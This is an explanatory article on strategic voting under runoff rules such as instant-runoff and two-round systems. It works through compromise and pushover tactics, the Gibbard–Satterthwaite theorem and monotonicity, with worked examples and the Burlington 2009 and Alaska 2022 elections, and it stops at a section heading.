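# Strategic voting in runoff elections: compromise, pushover and burying

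## How elimination rounds work and what counts as a strategic vote

Strategic voting, or tactical voting, means casting a ballot that departs from one's true preferences to get a better result. Almost every voting rule leaves some room for it. In runoff elections, candidates drop out in rounds until one is left, so whether a candidate wins can depend on whom he faces in the final round. A voter who cannot make his favourite more popular may still be able to change the favourite's last opponent, or to keep a candidate he fears out of the final round.

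Voting theorists call rules of this kind sequential elimination. Three of them are regularly used in politics. In instant-runoff voting (IRV), which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting, voters rank the candidates once, and the weakest are then eliminated one after another. Australia elects its House of Representatives this way. In a two-round runoff, voters choose one candidate, and if nobody wins a majority, the top two go to a second vote. France elects its president this way. Article 7 of the French constitution, reproduced in International IDEA's *Electoral system for the president*, sets the second ballot for the fourteenth day after the first. In an exhaustive ballot, people vote again in every round, and the last-placed candidate drops out each time. This suits bodies small enough to vote several times in a day, such as the British House of Commons when it elects its Speaker.

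### One electorate, three counts

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, with nineteen voters and four candidates, shows how the three rules work.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A | B | C | D |
| 5 | B | C | D | A |
| 4 | D | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |

Under IRV, each voter submits a full ranking. No candidate has the ten first-place votes needed for a majority, so C, who has the fewest with three, is eliminated. Those three ballots go to their next choice, D. A and D now have seven votes each, and B has five. B is eliminated next. B's five ballots rank C second, but C is already out, so they also go to D, who wins 12 to 7.

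In a two-round runoff, each voter marks a single name. A has seven votes and B has five, so those two go through, and C and D drop out together. In the second round, C's three supporters prefer A to B and D's four prefer B to A, so A wins 10 to 9.

| Count | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRV, round 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| IRV, round 2 | 7 | 5 | out | 7 |
| IRV, round 3 | 7 | out | out | 12 |
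| Two-round runoff, first vote | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Two-round runoff, second vote | 10 | 9 | out | out |

The same preferences thus elect D under IRV and A under the two-round runoff. IRV first removes only C, whose ballots then move D ahead of B before the next elimination. The two-round runoff eliminates D after the first round because he is one vote short of advancing. With three candidates, removing the last is the same as keeping the top two, so a three-candidate example works for both rules as long as voters keep the same ranking throughout.

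Under the exhaustive ballot, if all nineteen voters stick to their rankings, the tallies match the IRV rows and D wins. But they don't have to. After the first ballot, A's seven supporters know the tally, and they may well guess that C's three votes will now go to D. If they all stay with A, B drops out and D, their last choice, wins. If two of them vote for B instead, the second ballot gives B seven votes, D seven and A five. A then drops out and B beats D by 12 to 7, which all seven prefer.

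Two of A's supporters could have brought about the same result under IRV by ranking B first, but they would have had to decide before seeing any tally, because a voter cannot change an IRV ballot after casting it. The ballot also counts for its top-ranked candidate until he is eliminated, including in the last round if he reaches it. In a two-round runoff or an exhaustive ballot, by contrast, a voter can support one candidate in one round and a different one later, even if no single ranking would fit both choices.

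Voters can vote again in the second round, and their opinions may change as campaigning continues between the rounds. Bouton and Gratton (2015), in *Majority runoff elections*, therefore assume that every candidate in every possible second round has a chance of winning strictly between zero and one. In their model, a first-round voter can choose an opponent for his favourite but cannot be sure that the favourite will win.

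Real exhaustive ballots often depart from the textbook version. In House of Commons Speaker elections, according to UK Parliament's *MPs elect Speaker using new system* (2009), each round eliminates the last-placed candidate and everyone below 5 per cent, and any other candidate may withdraw within ten minutes of hearing the result. The Institute for Government records that the House adopted the system in 2001 and first used it in 2009. Parallel Parliament's *Election of Speaker Debate* (2019) gives the results of the first ballot of November 2019, in which 562 members voted: Lindsay Hoyle 211, Eleanor Laing 113, Chris Bryant 98, Harriet Harman 72, Rosie Winterton 46, Edward Leigh 12 and Meg Hillier 10. Hillier was eliminated for finishing last and Leigh for falling below 5 per cent. Their 22 supporters had to choose someone else, while the other 540 members, having seen the figures, could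 keep or change their vote.

### Sincere ballots and head-to-head comparisons

A ballot is sincere if it ranks the candidates in the voter's true order of preference. If voters can name only one candidate, a sincere vote goes to the remaining candidate they like best. The two supporters of A who moved to B in the second ballot were not voting sincerely, because A was still in the race.

Writers on voting use "strategic" in a wider and a narrower sense. In the wider sense, used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strategic voters cast whichever ballot they expect to serve them best, given what they know about the other voters. That ballot may match their true preferences. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2011) uses the narrower sense, in which a vote is strategic only if it differs from the voter's true order of preference. The narrower sense is more useful for discussing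 tactics, provided one adds that the voter departs from that order to affect the result. This condition excludes mistakes and protest votes.

In the final round, voters gain nothing by voting against their true preference. Only two candidates remain and the majority decides, so a vote for the less-liked candidate can only help that candidate win. Strategic voters in runoff elections therefore always try to influence who is eliminated in earlier rounds, and in what order.

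A head-to-head comparison counts how many voters prefer each of two candidates, which shows who would win a final between them. Among the nineteen voters above, A beats B by 10 to 9, B beats C by 16 to 3, and C beats A by 12 to 7, so the majorities form a cycle. D beats A but loses to B, and loses to C by 15 to 4. IRV nevertheless removes C first and elects D.

A candidate who beats every other candidate head-to-head is called the Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who proposed electing such a person. The nineteen voters have no Condorcet winner, but a second electorate from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of 21 voters, has one.

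| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C | D |
| 5 | A | C | B | D |
| 7 | B | D | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | D | A |

C beats each of the other candidates head to head: A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. But only six voters rank C first, against eight for A and seven for B. IRV first eliminates D, whom nobody ranks first, and then C. C's six ballots pass to B, who beats A by 13 to 8. The two-round runoff eliminates C in the first round, and B again wins.

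Something like this seems to have happened in Peru's 2006 presidential election. Bouton and Gratton cite polls in which Lourdes Flores Nano would have beaten either of her two serious rivals, Ollanta Humala and Alan García, in the second round, but she never reached it. Polls about hypothetical runoffs are weaker evidence than a count of ranked ballots would be. Whenever a rule eliminates a Condorcet winner, a majority of voters prefer that candidate to the one who wins, as eleven of the 21 do in the example, and these voters have a reason to wish they had voted differently.

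### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* that every voting rule of practical interest sometimes gives a voter reason to misreport their preferences. The economist Mark Satterthwaite reached the same result independently two years later. As Conitzer and Walsh point out in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, "manipulation" is a technical term in this literature. It means gaining by misreporting one's preferences and implies no moral judgment.

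The theorem covers rules that take a ranking from each voter and return exactly one winner without using chance. Suppose that voters may hold and submit any ranking, that at least three candidates can each win under some set of ballots, and that no voter is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins. Then the rule can be manipulated. Let P be the list of all voters' true rankings and f(P) the winner it produces. For at least one P, some voter can submit a false ranking, changing the list to P′, and get a winner f(P′) that he truly prefers to f(P), while every other ballot stays the same.

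Each condition is needed. If only two candidates can win, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. A dictator has no reason to lie either, and the other voters' ballots have no effect. Some rules that use chance are also safe from manipulation, such as electing the top candidate on a randomly drawn ballot, but the options are limited. Conitzer and Walsh report a later theorem of Gibbard's that every such rule is a lottery over rules in which either at most one voter affects the result or at most two candidates can win. Restricting voters' preferences helps more. If all voters judge the candidates by their place on the same left–right line, and each likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction, then electing the median voter's favourite is safe from manipulation. None of the three runoffs uses this rule.

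IRV meets the conditions if it has a fixed way of breaking ties, since any candidate can win if enough voters rank them first, and no voter is a dictator. The other two rules do not quite fit the statement, because voters choose again in each round instead of submitting a single ranking. Gibbard's paper covers them with a more general theorem about games, which says that, trivial cases aside, no game without chance moves can guarantee every player, whatever their preferences, a strategy that is best against anything the others might do. In an exhaustive ballot, therefore, no fixed policy is best for every voter whatever the others do, including always voting for one's favourite among the remaining candidates.

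The theorem guarantees only that there is at least one electorate in which some voter gains by casting a false ballot, and that electorate may be very unusual. It does not show which false ballot helps. It applies to both IRV and the Coombs rule, which removes the candidate with the most last places each round, yet the two turn out to be open to quite different tactics. It also does not show how often voters can gain. Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki, in the Journal of Politics blog post *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, treat how common and how strong the incentives under IRV are as a separate question that only data on voters' preferences can settle. Nor does the theorem account for risk. It compares two results with all the other ballots held fixed, but a real voter has to guess at those ballots, and a false ranking that helps under one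 guess can hurt under another.

### One voter or a group

The theorem is about a single voter, but one ballot almost never changes the result of a large election, so most research on runoff rules looks at groups. In the nineteen-voter example, A beat B in the second round of the two-round runoff, but C's three supporters preferred D to A. If only one of them votes for D in the first round, D ties with B at five votes and the tie-break decides which of them advances. If two of them do, D advances with six votes and beats A by 12 to 7.

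Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, defines an election as open to coalitional manipulation if a group of voters could change their ballots and elect a candidate they all prefer to the original winner. The group can be any size, and its members can cast different ballots. A single voter counts as a group, so any election that one voter can manipulate is also open to coalitional manipulation, but some elections can be manipulated only by a larger group. Green-Armytage describes the opposite case, calling sincere voting a "core equilibrium" when no group could do better by changing its votes.

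Conitzer and Walsh use the term a little differently. They ask whether a given set of voters can make a given candidate win, regardless of what those voters truly prefer. They note that these voters might not need to misreport their preferences.

The number of elections open to coalitional manipulation is an upper limit on how often groups succeed, because a group that could gain from manipulating may not do so. Its members have to discover the opportunity and agree on who does what, and nobody can enforce the agreement. Durand acknowledges this criticism of the measure.

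### Three ways to misreport

Researchers distinguish three main tactics in elimination rounds. A voter compromises when he ranks a less-liked but stronger candidate above his favourite to get that candidate elected. He uses pushover when he ranks a weak candidate first so that his favourite faces that candidate, rather than a stronger rival, in the final round. He buries a strong rival when he ranks that rival below his true preference to get the rival eliminated or beaten.

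C's two supporters who voted for D were compromising, and so were A's two who moved to B. Their ballots alone would not have shown this, because a first-round vote for someone other than one's favourite may be a compromise or a pushover, depending on whether the voter wants that candidate to win the election or to lose in the next round.

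## Compromise: putting a stronger candidate above one's favourite

Compromise is most familiar from plurality elections, in which voters mark one name and the candidate with the most votes wins. Supporters of a small party often vote for a bigger one to keep out a party they like even less. With elimination rounds, many of those voters no longer face this choice, but supporters of a candidate who is strong enough to reach the final and too weak to win it do.

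### A centrist who drops out too early

Take 100 voters and three candidates: R on the right, L on the left and C in the centre.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | R | C | L |
| 35 | L | C | R |
| 15 | C | R | L |
| 10 | C | L | R |

If everyone votes sincerely under IRV, C has the fewest first-place votes, 25, and is eliminated. Fifteen of C's ballots transfer to R and ten to L, so R, the last choice of L's 35 supporters, wins by 55 to 45. But C is the Condorcet winner, because C would beat R head-to-head by 60 to 40 and L by 65 to 35.

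Now suppose some of them put C first and L second. Each switch moves one vote from L to C, narrowing the ten-vote gap between the two candidates by two.

| L supporters who put C first | R | L | C | Out first | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 35 | 25 | C | R beats L, 55–45 |
| 4 | 40 | 31 | 29 | C | R beats L, 55–45 |
| 5 | 40 | 30 | 30 | L or C, by tie-break | depends on the tie-break |
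| 6 | 40 | 29 | 31 | L | C beats R, 60–40 |
| 20 | 40 | 15 | 45 | L | C beats R, 60–40 |
| 35 | 40 | 0 | 60 | L | C beats R, 60–40 |

With six switchers, L drops out, his 29 remaining ballots pass to C, and C wins. If only four switch, C still drops out and those four ballots go back to L, so the result doesn't change.

In this electorate, extra L supporters switching to C cannot make the compromise fail. R keeps his 40 first places throughout, so further switches can only push L further into last place. C's total in the final is also the same however many switch, because every L supporter counts for C there, either directly or after L is eliminated. The switchers need only prefer C to R, even if they don't like C much.

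With only three candidates, the same arithmetic holds for a two-round runoff. Even in an exhaustive ballot, L's supporters cannot switch to C after the first round, because C finishes last in it and drops out.

### When a majority prefers someone else

As in the example, whenever more than half of the voters prefer some candidate X to W, the winner under sincere ballots, they can elect X by all ranking him first. X then starts the count with more than half of the first places, and he keeps at least that many votes in every round because a ballot never leaves a candidate who is still in the race. The other candidates share less than half of the votes, so X is never last. In a two-round runoff he wins at the first vote, and in an exhaustive ballot he wins as long as the same voters stay with him.

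Usually far fewer voters need to change their ballots. In the example, 60 voters prefer C to R. Of these, 25 already rank C first, and it is enough for six of the other 35 to do the same.

Such a majority exists when the count eliminates a Condorcet winner. It also exists whenever majority preferences form a cycle, because every candidate then loses head-to-head to at least one other. Green-Armytage uses this argument to prove that IRV and the two-round runoff are always vulnerable to compromise when there is a cycle.

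A minority can sometimes change the winner by compromising too. Suppose 28 voters rank X>W>Y, 32 rank W>X>Y, 30 rank Y>W>X and ten rank Y>X>W. If everyone votes sincerely, X is eliminated and W beats Y by 60 to 40. W would also beat X by 62 to 38, so no majority prefers another candidate to W. But if six of the last ten voters put X first, X and Y have 34 votes each and W is eliminated with 32. Those 32 votes go to X, who beats Y by 66 to 34, so the six voters get their second choice instead of their last.

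This works only because so few voters rank W first. Green-Armytage proves that if a Condorcet winner is the sincere favourite of more than a third of the voters, no group can gain by misreporting its preferences under IRV or a two-round runoff. The Condorcet winner's supporters have no reason to desert him, so he keeps more than a third of the vote. With that share he cannot be last while three or more candidates remain, and two rivals cannot both finish ahead of him. He therefore reaches the final, where he beats any opponent.

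### Why a second choice is not enough

Advocates of IRV often tell voters that they can safely rank their favourite first, because their ballot will pass to their second choice if the favourite is eliminated. This is true for some voters, such as the ten who rank C>L>R in the first example. Under plurality voting, R would win with 40 votes unless these ten gave up C and voted for L. Under IRV, they can rank C first, and their ballots will pass to L when C is eliminated.

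L's supporters don't get the same protection. Their ballots stay with L until he loses in the final round. C has already been eliminated by then, so the count never uses the second-place rankings that 35 voters gave C.

IRV reduces the need to compromise but does not eliminate it. Green-Armytage reports that in any election where no voter has a reason to compromise under plurality voting, no voter has one under IRV or the two-round runoff either. This result does not show how often voters have such a reason under each rule.

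### The criterion against deserting a favourite

Some writers call this tactic "favourite-burying", because a voter who compromises moves his own favourite down the ballot. The name can be confused with burying a rival, but a compromising voter lowers his favourite only to put someone else first. L's supporters could not have buried R, since he was already at the bottom of their ballots.

Voting theorists use the sincere favourite criterion to test whether a rule ever forces a voter to compromise. A rule meets it if, whatever ballots the others cast, each voter can get the best result available to them with a ballot that puts their true favourite first. They may still have to misreport the rest of their ranking.

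A single voter is enough to show that IRV fails the test. If five of L's supporters in the first example put C first, R has 40 first places and L and C have 30 each. One more voter then joins, who prefers L to C and C to R. If he ranks L first, however he orders the other two, C drops out with 30 votes to L's 31, and his last choice, R, beats L by 55 to 46. If he ranks C first, L drops out, and his second choice, C, beats R by 61 to 40.

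As well as compromise, the criterion rules out cases in which a voter has to put someone else first to help his favourite win, as in pushover.

Approval voting meets the criterion. Voters mark as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most marks wins, so marking one's favourite can only help that candidate. L's supporters would still have to decide whether to mark C as well for tactical reasons. Green-Armytage counts marking C in this way as compromising too, but they would never have to place C above L.

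### Burlington, 2009

Published ballot records allow the same calculation for real elections, on the assumption that the rankings were sincere.

Burlington, Vermont, held its second mayoral election under IRV in March 2009. *Some Analysis of the 2009 Burlington IRV Election* (Bouricius, 2009) reports 2,951 first-count votes for the Republican Kurt Wright, 2,585 for the Progressive incumbent Bob Kiss, 2,063 for the Democrat Andy Montroll and 1,306 for the independent Dan Smith, with a Green candidate and write-ins far behind. After Smith and the minor candidates were eliminated, Wright had 3,294 votes, Kiss 2,981 and Montroll 2,554. Montroll was eliminated next. His ballots favoured Kiss over Wright by nearly two to one, so Kiss won by 4,313 to 4,061.

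Montroll was the Condorcet winner. Bristow-Johnson (2023), in *The failure of Instant Runoff to accomplish the purpose*, counts 4,064 voters who ranked Montroll above Kiss and 3,476 who ranked Kiss above Montroll. In the three-way round, 1,510 of Wright's voters ranked Montroll next, ahead of Kiss. If 371 of those voters had put Montroll first, Wright would have fallen to last place by two votes, 2,923 to Montroll's 2,925. Montroll would then have beaten Kiss.

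The 4,064 voters were a majority of those who expressed a preference between the two men, but only 45 per cent of the 8,980 who voted. The proof above requires more than half of all ballots, so it doesn't by itself show that the tactic would have worked. The tactic would still have worked, because 4,064 first places would have given Montroll more than a third of the vote, enough to reach the final, where he would have beaten either opponent.

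Bristow-Johnson also calculates what would have happened if some of Wright's supporters had stayed at home. Wright would have fallen below Montroll only if 741 of them had done so. If all 741 had preferred Montroll to Kiss, Montroll would have lost their votes in the final round and been beaten by Kiss, 3,476 to 3,323. Bristow-Johnson's scenario therefore combines 587 such voters with 154 who had ranked only Wright. Compromise needs half as many voters, and their votes still count for Montroll in the final round.

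### Alaska, August 2022

Alaska first used IRV statewide in a special election for its seat in the US House of Representatives, after the death of the Republican Don Young. Two Republicans, former governor Sarah Palin and Nick Begich, faced the Democrat Mary Peltola. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, reconstructed the ballots from the state's records:

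| First choice | Second choice Begich | Second choice Palin | Second choice Peltola | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |

In Alaska's 2022 special election, Begich finished third and was eliminated, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. Clelland (2023) points out in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* that only Begich's voters had their second choices counted. Palin's and Peltola's supporters had overwhelmingly favoured Begich as their second choice, and he would have beaten either woman head-to-head.

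Palin's voters were in the same position as L's supporters. She led Begich by 5,163 votes, so he would have finished one vote ahead of her if 2,582 of her voters had ranked him first instead. Of the 34,049 people who ranked Palin first and Begich second, about one in thirteen could have made Begich the winner instead of Peltola by switching that order, compared with one in four of the corresponding group in Burlington.

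| | Burlington 2009 | Alaska 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | Kiss | Peltola |
| Condorcet winner, third in the count | Montroll | Begich |
| His result against the winner | 4,064–3,476 | 87,859–79,451 |
| His result against the other finalist | 4,597–3,664 (Wright) | 101,217–63,618 (Palin) |
| Other finalist's lead over him | 740 | 5,163 |
| Switchers needed | 371 | 2,582 |
| Voters who could have switched | 1,510 | 34,049 |

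The real number of Alaska voters who could have switched may have been larger, because some of the 21,272 people who voted only for Palin may have preferred Begich to Peltola without recording it. Palin left the rest of her own ballot blank and discouraged her supporters from ranking anyone else (Mantell, 2022, *73% of Alaska Voters Ranked Multiple Candidates in Special U.S. House Election*).

Voting sincerely for Palin could even be worse than not voting. Graham-Squire and McCune show that if 6,000 of the voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had stayed at home, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have won.

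### The reply from IRV's defenders

Defenders of IRV answer that such elections are rare, and that voters can hardly see them coming.

The record supports the claim that IRV winners rarely lose head-to-head to another candidate. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) examined 538 American ranked elections, 510 of them for public office between 2004 and 2024. They discuss four in which this happened. In two of them, Burlington and Alaska, IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner. The other two, a Minneapolis council race in 2021 and an Oakland school board race in 2022, had no Condorcet winner, but a candidate eliminated before the final would have beaten the eventual winner head-to-head, by 73 votes in Minneapolis and 46 in Oakland.

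The small share of four in 538 is an average over every kind of contest, including those with an obvious winner. Graham-Squire and McCune attribute Alaska's result to the closeness of the race and its unusual politics, with two Republicans splitting a Republican-leaning electorate and one of them a polarising national figure. A voter who knows that the race has three serious candidates should expect a higher risk than the average. The figure also leaves out cases like the minority compromise above, in which IRV elects the Condorcet winner but a group of voters could still defeat him.

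*Response to Faulty Analysis of Burlington IRV Election* (Bouricius 2009), written for the pro-IRV group FairVote, argues that just over a quarter of Wright's supporters would have had to abandon him, that nobody thought this a sensible strategy, and that it had no effect on how the candidates campaigned. A quarter is too high for a compromise, because it is roughly the share needed if the deserters vote for Kiss. A vote that moves from Wright to Montroll closes the gap between them twice as fast. But Bouricius makes a good point about foresight. Wright led until the last round, so his supporters would have had to foresee that he would narrowly lose the final to Kiss, that Montroll would have beaten Kiss, and that Montroll was about to be eliminated.

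Alaskan voters had more polling to guide them. Juneau Empire's *Dunleavy, Begich, Murkowski remain favorites in new poll* covered an early July survey of 1,201 likely voters, which gave Peltola a slight edge over Palin and showed the two Republicans, Palin and Begich, close together. In the same week, KCAW's *Statewide opinion poll shows Palin sinking in race for Congress* (2022) reported polling that put Palin a point behind Begich and had Begich winning the final round. Must Read Alaska's *New poll shows Nick Begich beats Democrat Mary Peltola* put Begich at 29.6 per cent and Palin at 29.4. On those figures Palin would be eliminated first, and her supporters' ballots would transfer to Begich without any tactical voting. In the election, she finished 2.7 points ahead of him. Mantell, however, writes that polling had shown Begich as likely to finish last.

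Nobody could have known from this whether compromise would be necessary, but the July polls suggested that Peltola would beat Palin and lose to Begich. A Palin supporter who believed that and wanted above all to stop Peltola gave up only Palin's slim chance of winning by ranking Begich first.

IRV also has a defence that doesn't depend on how often the problem arises. Because IRV ignores a voter's second choice while the first is still in the race, L's supporters cannot save C without ranking C above L. But it also means that ranking C second can never hurt L. Theorists call this property later-no-harm, and Bouricius considers it far more important than electing the Condorcet winner. Green-Armytage cites a proof that any rule which always elects the Condorcet winner violates later-no-harm. To those who defend IRV this way, Montroll and Begich simply had too few first choices. Mantell reports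 that Rob Richie, then FairVote's president, accepted that Begich was well placed to beat Peltola head-to-head but said that a candidate who finishes last doesn't win.

Voters have differed on whether to keep IRV. Burlington repealed it in 2010 by 52 per cent to 48, when Kiss's administration was also in trouble over other matters, and brought it back for mayoral elections in 2024. Alaskans have twice voted against repeal. In the more recent vote, in November 2026, 53.5 per cent voted to keep IRV, according to the unofficial count reported in *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (Percival, 2026).

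In 2024 Alaska's Republicans spared their voters the need to compromise by uniting behind one candidate. Vanderklipp (2026), in *From Peltola to Begich, Ranked Choice Voting Delivered What Alaskans Wanted*, argues that ranked-choice voting lets people back a favourite without spoiling the election for their second choice. That was true of Begich's supporters in August 2022, but not of the 34,049 voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second. Vanderklipp also describes the party's response. For the November 2022 election it urged supporters to "rank the red", meaning both Republicans in either order, and Peltola won again. In 2024 its slogan was "drop if not on top", meaning that Republicans who trailed another Republican in the primary should withdraw. Begich led the Republicans in the primary, the others withdrew, and he beat Peltola in November as the only Republican on the ballot.

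## Pushover: lending votes to a weak opponent

Unlike a voter who compromises, giving up on his favourite to stop someone worse, a voter who uses pushover votes for a weak rival to help his favourite win. The tactic suits a candidate who is sure of reaching the final but would lose it to one rival and win it against another. Some of the candidate's supporters vote for the weaker rival in the early count, the stronger rival is eliminated, and the favourite wins the final. *Monotonicity and non-monotonicity at PR-STV elections*, an article on the multi-seat relative of IRV, describes the tactic from the candidate's side. She diverts some of her support to a weak opponent so that a third candidate is eliminated, then beats the weak opponent with votes transferred from the third candidate's supporters, who prefer her to the weak opponent.

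### A favourite who would lose the final

Take 100 voters choosing between X, a strong rival S and a weak rival W.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | X | S | W |
| 15 | S | X | W |
| 14 | S | W | X |
| 26 | W | S | X |

If everyone votes sincerely under IRV, W is eliminated with 26 first-place votes, his ballots all go to S, and S beats X by 55 to 45. X would have won a final against W by 60 to 40.

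Now suppose that k of X's 45 supporters lend their votes to W by ranking W first, X second and S last. X then has 45 − k first places, S still has 29 and W has 26 + k. X wins if three things are true:

- W finishes ahead of S: 26 + k > 29, so k > 3.
- X also finishes ahead of S: 45 − k > 29, so k < 16.
- X beats W in the final, after S's ballots have gone 15 to X and 14 to W: 60 − k > 40 + k, so k < 10.

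Under IRV the third condition is stricter than the second, so X needs between four and nine lenders. The full count for every k follows.

| Lenders | Out first | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | W | S beats X, 55–45 | S |
| 3 | S or W, by tie-break | X beats W, 57–43, or S beats X, 55–45 | depends on the tie-break |
| 4–9 | S | X beats W, by 56–44 down to 51–49 | X |
| 10 | S | X and W tie, 50–50 | depends on the tie-break |
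| 11–15 | S | W beats X, by 51–49 up to 55–45 | W |
| 16 | X or S, by tie-break | S beats W, 58–42, or W beats X, 56–44 | depends on the tie-break |
| 17–23 | X | S beats W, by 57–43 down to 51–49 | S |
| 24 | X | S and W tie, 50–50 | depends on the tie-break |
| 25–45 | – | none, because W has a majority of first places | W |

One or two lenders do no harm, because W still drops out and their ballots return to X. With 11 to 16 lenders, X reaches the final against W but has given away too many votes to win it. With 17 to 23, X doesn't reach the final, and his remaining supporters' ballots go to S, who wins as he would have without tactical voting. With 25 or more, W wins on the first count, although 74 of the 100 voters prefer S to him.

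### Why a second vote makes it easier

In a two-round runoff, the lenders can vote for W in the first round and for X in the second. The first two conditions stay the same, but the number of lenders no longer affects the second round. All 45 of X's supporters and 15 of S's vote for X, who beats W 60 to 40. Pushover therefore works for any number of lenders from four to 15.

| Lenders | Winner under IRV | Winner under the two-round runoff |
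|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | S | S, 55–45 over X |
| 3 | tie-break | tie-break |
| 4–9 | X | X, 60–40 over W |
| 10 | tie-break | X, 60–40 over W |
| 11–15 | W | X, 60–40 over W |
| 16 | tie-break | tie-break |
| 17–23 | S | S, 74–26 over W |
| 24 | tie-break | S, 74–26 over W |
| 25–45 | W | W, by a first-round majority |

Under IRV, each lender's ballot counts for W instead of X in the final, which cuts X's lead by two. X would beat W by 20 votes if everyone voted sincerely, so ten lenders are enough to produce a tie. If voters vote again in the final, the lenders can all return to X, and the only remaining risks are in the first round.

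In some electorates the tactic cannot work under IRV. Suppose only seven of S's 29 supporters, instead of 15, prefer X to W. X would still beat W head-to-head, by 52 to 48. He needs at least four lenders to push S into last place, but under IRV two are enough to erase his four-vote lead in the final, so no number of lenders can elect him. In a two-round runoff, any number from four to 15 still can.

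An exhaustive ballot with three candidates works like the two-round runoff. If it starts with more candidates, the lenders have a further advantage, because they can wait until three are left and use the previous round's tally to judge how many votes W needs.

FairVote's *Monotonicity and IRV*, written in defence of IRV, makes the same distinction. It cites the 2008 American presidential primaries as a case where separate votes removed the danger to the favourite. The radio host Rush Limbaugh urged conservative listeners to vote for Hillary Clinton in the Democratic contest. John McCain was already assured of the Republican nomination, so he could not lose his place in the general election however many of his supporters crossed over.

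An ordinary two-round runoff offers no such guarantee, and the weeks between the votes add another risk. Miller (2002), in *The 2002 French Presidential Election*, notes that turnout can change between rounds, as well as opinions. Such changes could erase a 52–48 lead over W, though a 60–40 lead might survive them. If W won, the voters who lent W their votes would have helped elect their last choice by eliminating their second.

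### Ranking a candidate higher and making him lose

The IRV table, read in reverse, shows that ranking X higher can make him lose. With four lenders, X wins. Suppose these four voters now move X from second place to first and change nothing else, so that their ballots read X>W>S. X again has 45 first places, W is eliminated with 26, and S beats X by 55 to 45. X loses even though four ballots have become more favourable to him and none has become less so. He would also lose if only two of the four voters made this change.

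A voting rule is monotonic if raising a candidate on some ballots, with the others kept in the same order, never turns him from a winner into a loser, and lowering him never turns him from a loser into a winner. *The Australian Vote* (2025) traces both kinds of failure under IRV to a change in which two candidates reach the final round. X's additional first places never hurt him against a given opponent, but they came from W, who then fell behind S. X therefore faced S, whom he could not beat.

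Miller (2012) stresses in *Closeness Matters* that monotonicity failure is a property of the voting rule, because showing it takes two sets of ballots and an election produces only one. Defenders of IRV who say they have never seen a non-monotonic result are therefore looking for something that a normal count cannot show, though a recount could. In an example from Woodall (1995), in *Monotonicity*, officials are about to declare a candidate elected when they find that two ballots in a rival's pile actually rank him first, and he loses once they correct the count.

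FairVote objects to the way critics describe the paradox. It argues that extra first-place votes alone can never defeat a candidate under IRV. The harm comes from the other candidate's loss of support, and would be the same if the voters concerned had stayed at home. This is correct. If X's four lenders did not vote, W would have 26 votes to S's 29, and S would beat X by 55 to 41. New voters who ranked X first could not hurt him either. But someone who is already voting can give X a first-place vote only by taking it from another candidate, as the four lenders would if they moved their votes from W to X.

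*A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) offers a more ambitious defence. IRV lets supporters of a minor candidate help choose between the major ones, but supporters of a major candidate have no such influence while their candidate is still in the race. When a minor candidate gains enough votes to become a major one, his own supporters therefore lose that influence. In the example, W's 26 sincere supporters elect S when W is last, but they have no say between S and X when the lenders lift W into second place. On this view, anyone who wants IRV to treat major and minor candidates differently has to accept some failures of monotonicity. Whether the distinction justifies those failures is a question of values.

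### Smith's proof

In *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*, John H. Smith (1973) showed that no rule in a family of three-candidate runoffs is monotonic. In these rules, a first place is worth one point, a second place t points and a third place nothing, where t is any number from 0 to 1. The candidate with the lowest total drops out, and a majority then chooses between the other two. At t = 0 only first places count, which is IRV. At t = 1 first and second places count equally, so the candidate with the most last places drops out, which is the Coombs rule.

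The proof, which *Theorems about "Point Runoff" single-winner voting systems* reproduces, needs only one electorate of 37 voters.

| Voters | Ballot | Changed ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A>B>C | – |
| 4 | A>C>B | – |
| 9 | B>C>A | – |
| 3 | B>A>C | A>B>C |
| 8 | C>A>B | – |
| 3 | C>B>A | C>A>B |

On the original ballots, A has 14 + 11t points, B has 12 + 13t and C has 11 + 13t. C is one point behind B for every t, and is also behind A for any t up to 1. C therefore drops out, and A beats B by 22 to 15.

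The six voters in the two groups of three now change their ballots as shown, each moving A up one place, past B. B loses 1 − t points on each of the three ballots where A moves into first place and t points on each of the other three. His total loss is 3(1 − t) + 3t, which is three points whatever t is. A gains those three points, and C's total stays the same. B was one point ahead of C and is now two behind, so B drops out instead of C, and C beats A by 20 to 17.

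The six voters can change their ballots one at a time. A wins at the start but not at the end, so at some step a single voter stops A from winning by ranking him higher.

Under IRV, only the three changes in first place affect who is eliminated, and under the Coombs rule, only the three in last place do. Smith's example changes three ballots of each kind, so it covers both rules and everything in between. According to Miller, Doron and Kronick made the connection to rules in actual use four years later, when they pointed out that Smith's class of runoffs includes the single transferable vote, of which IRV is the single-winner form.

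### A monotonicity failure is not always an opportunity

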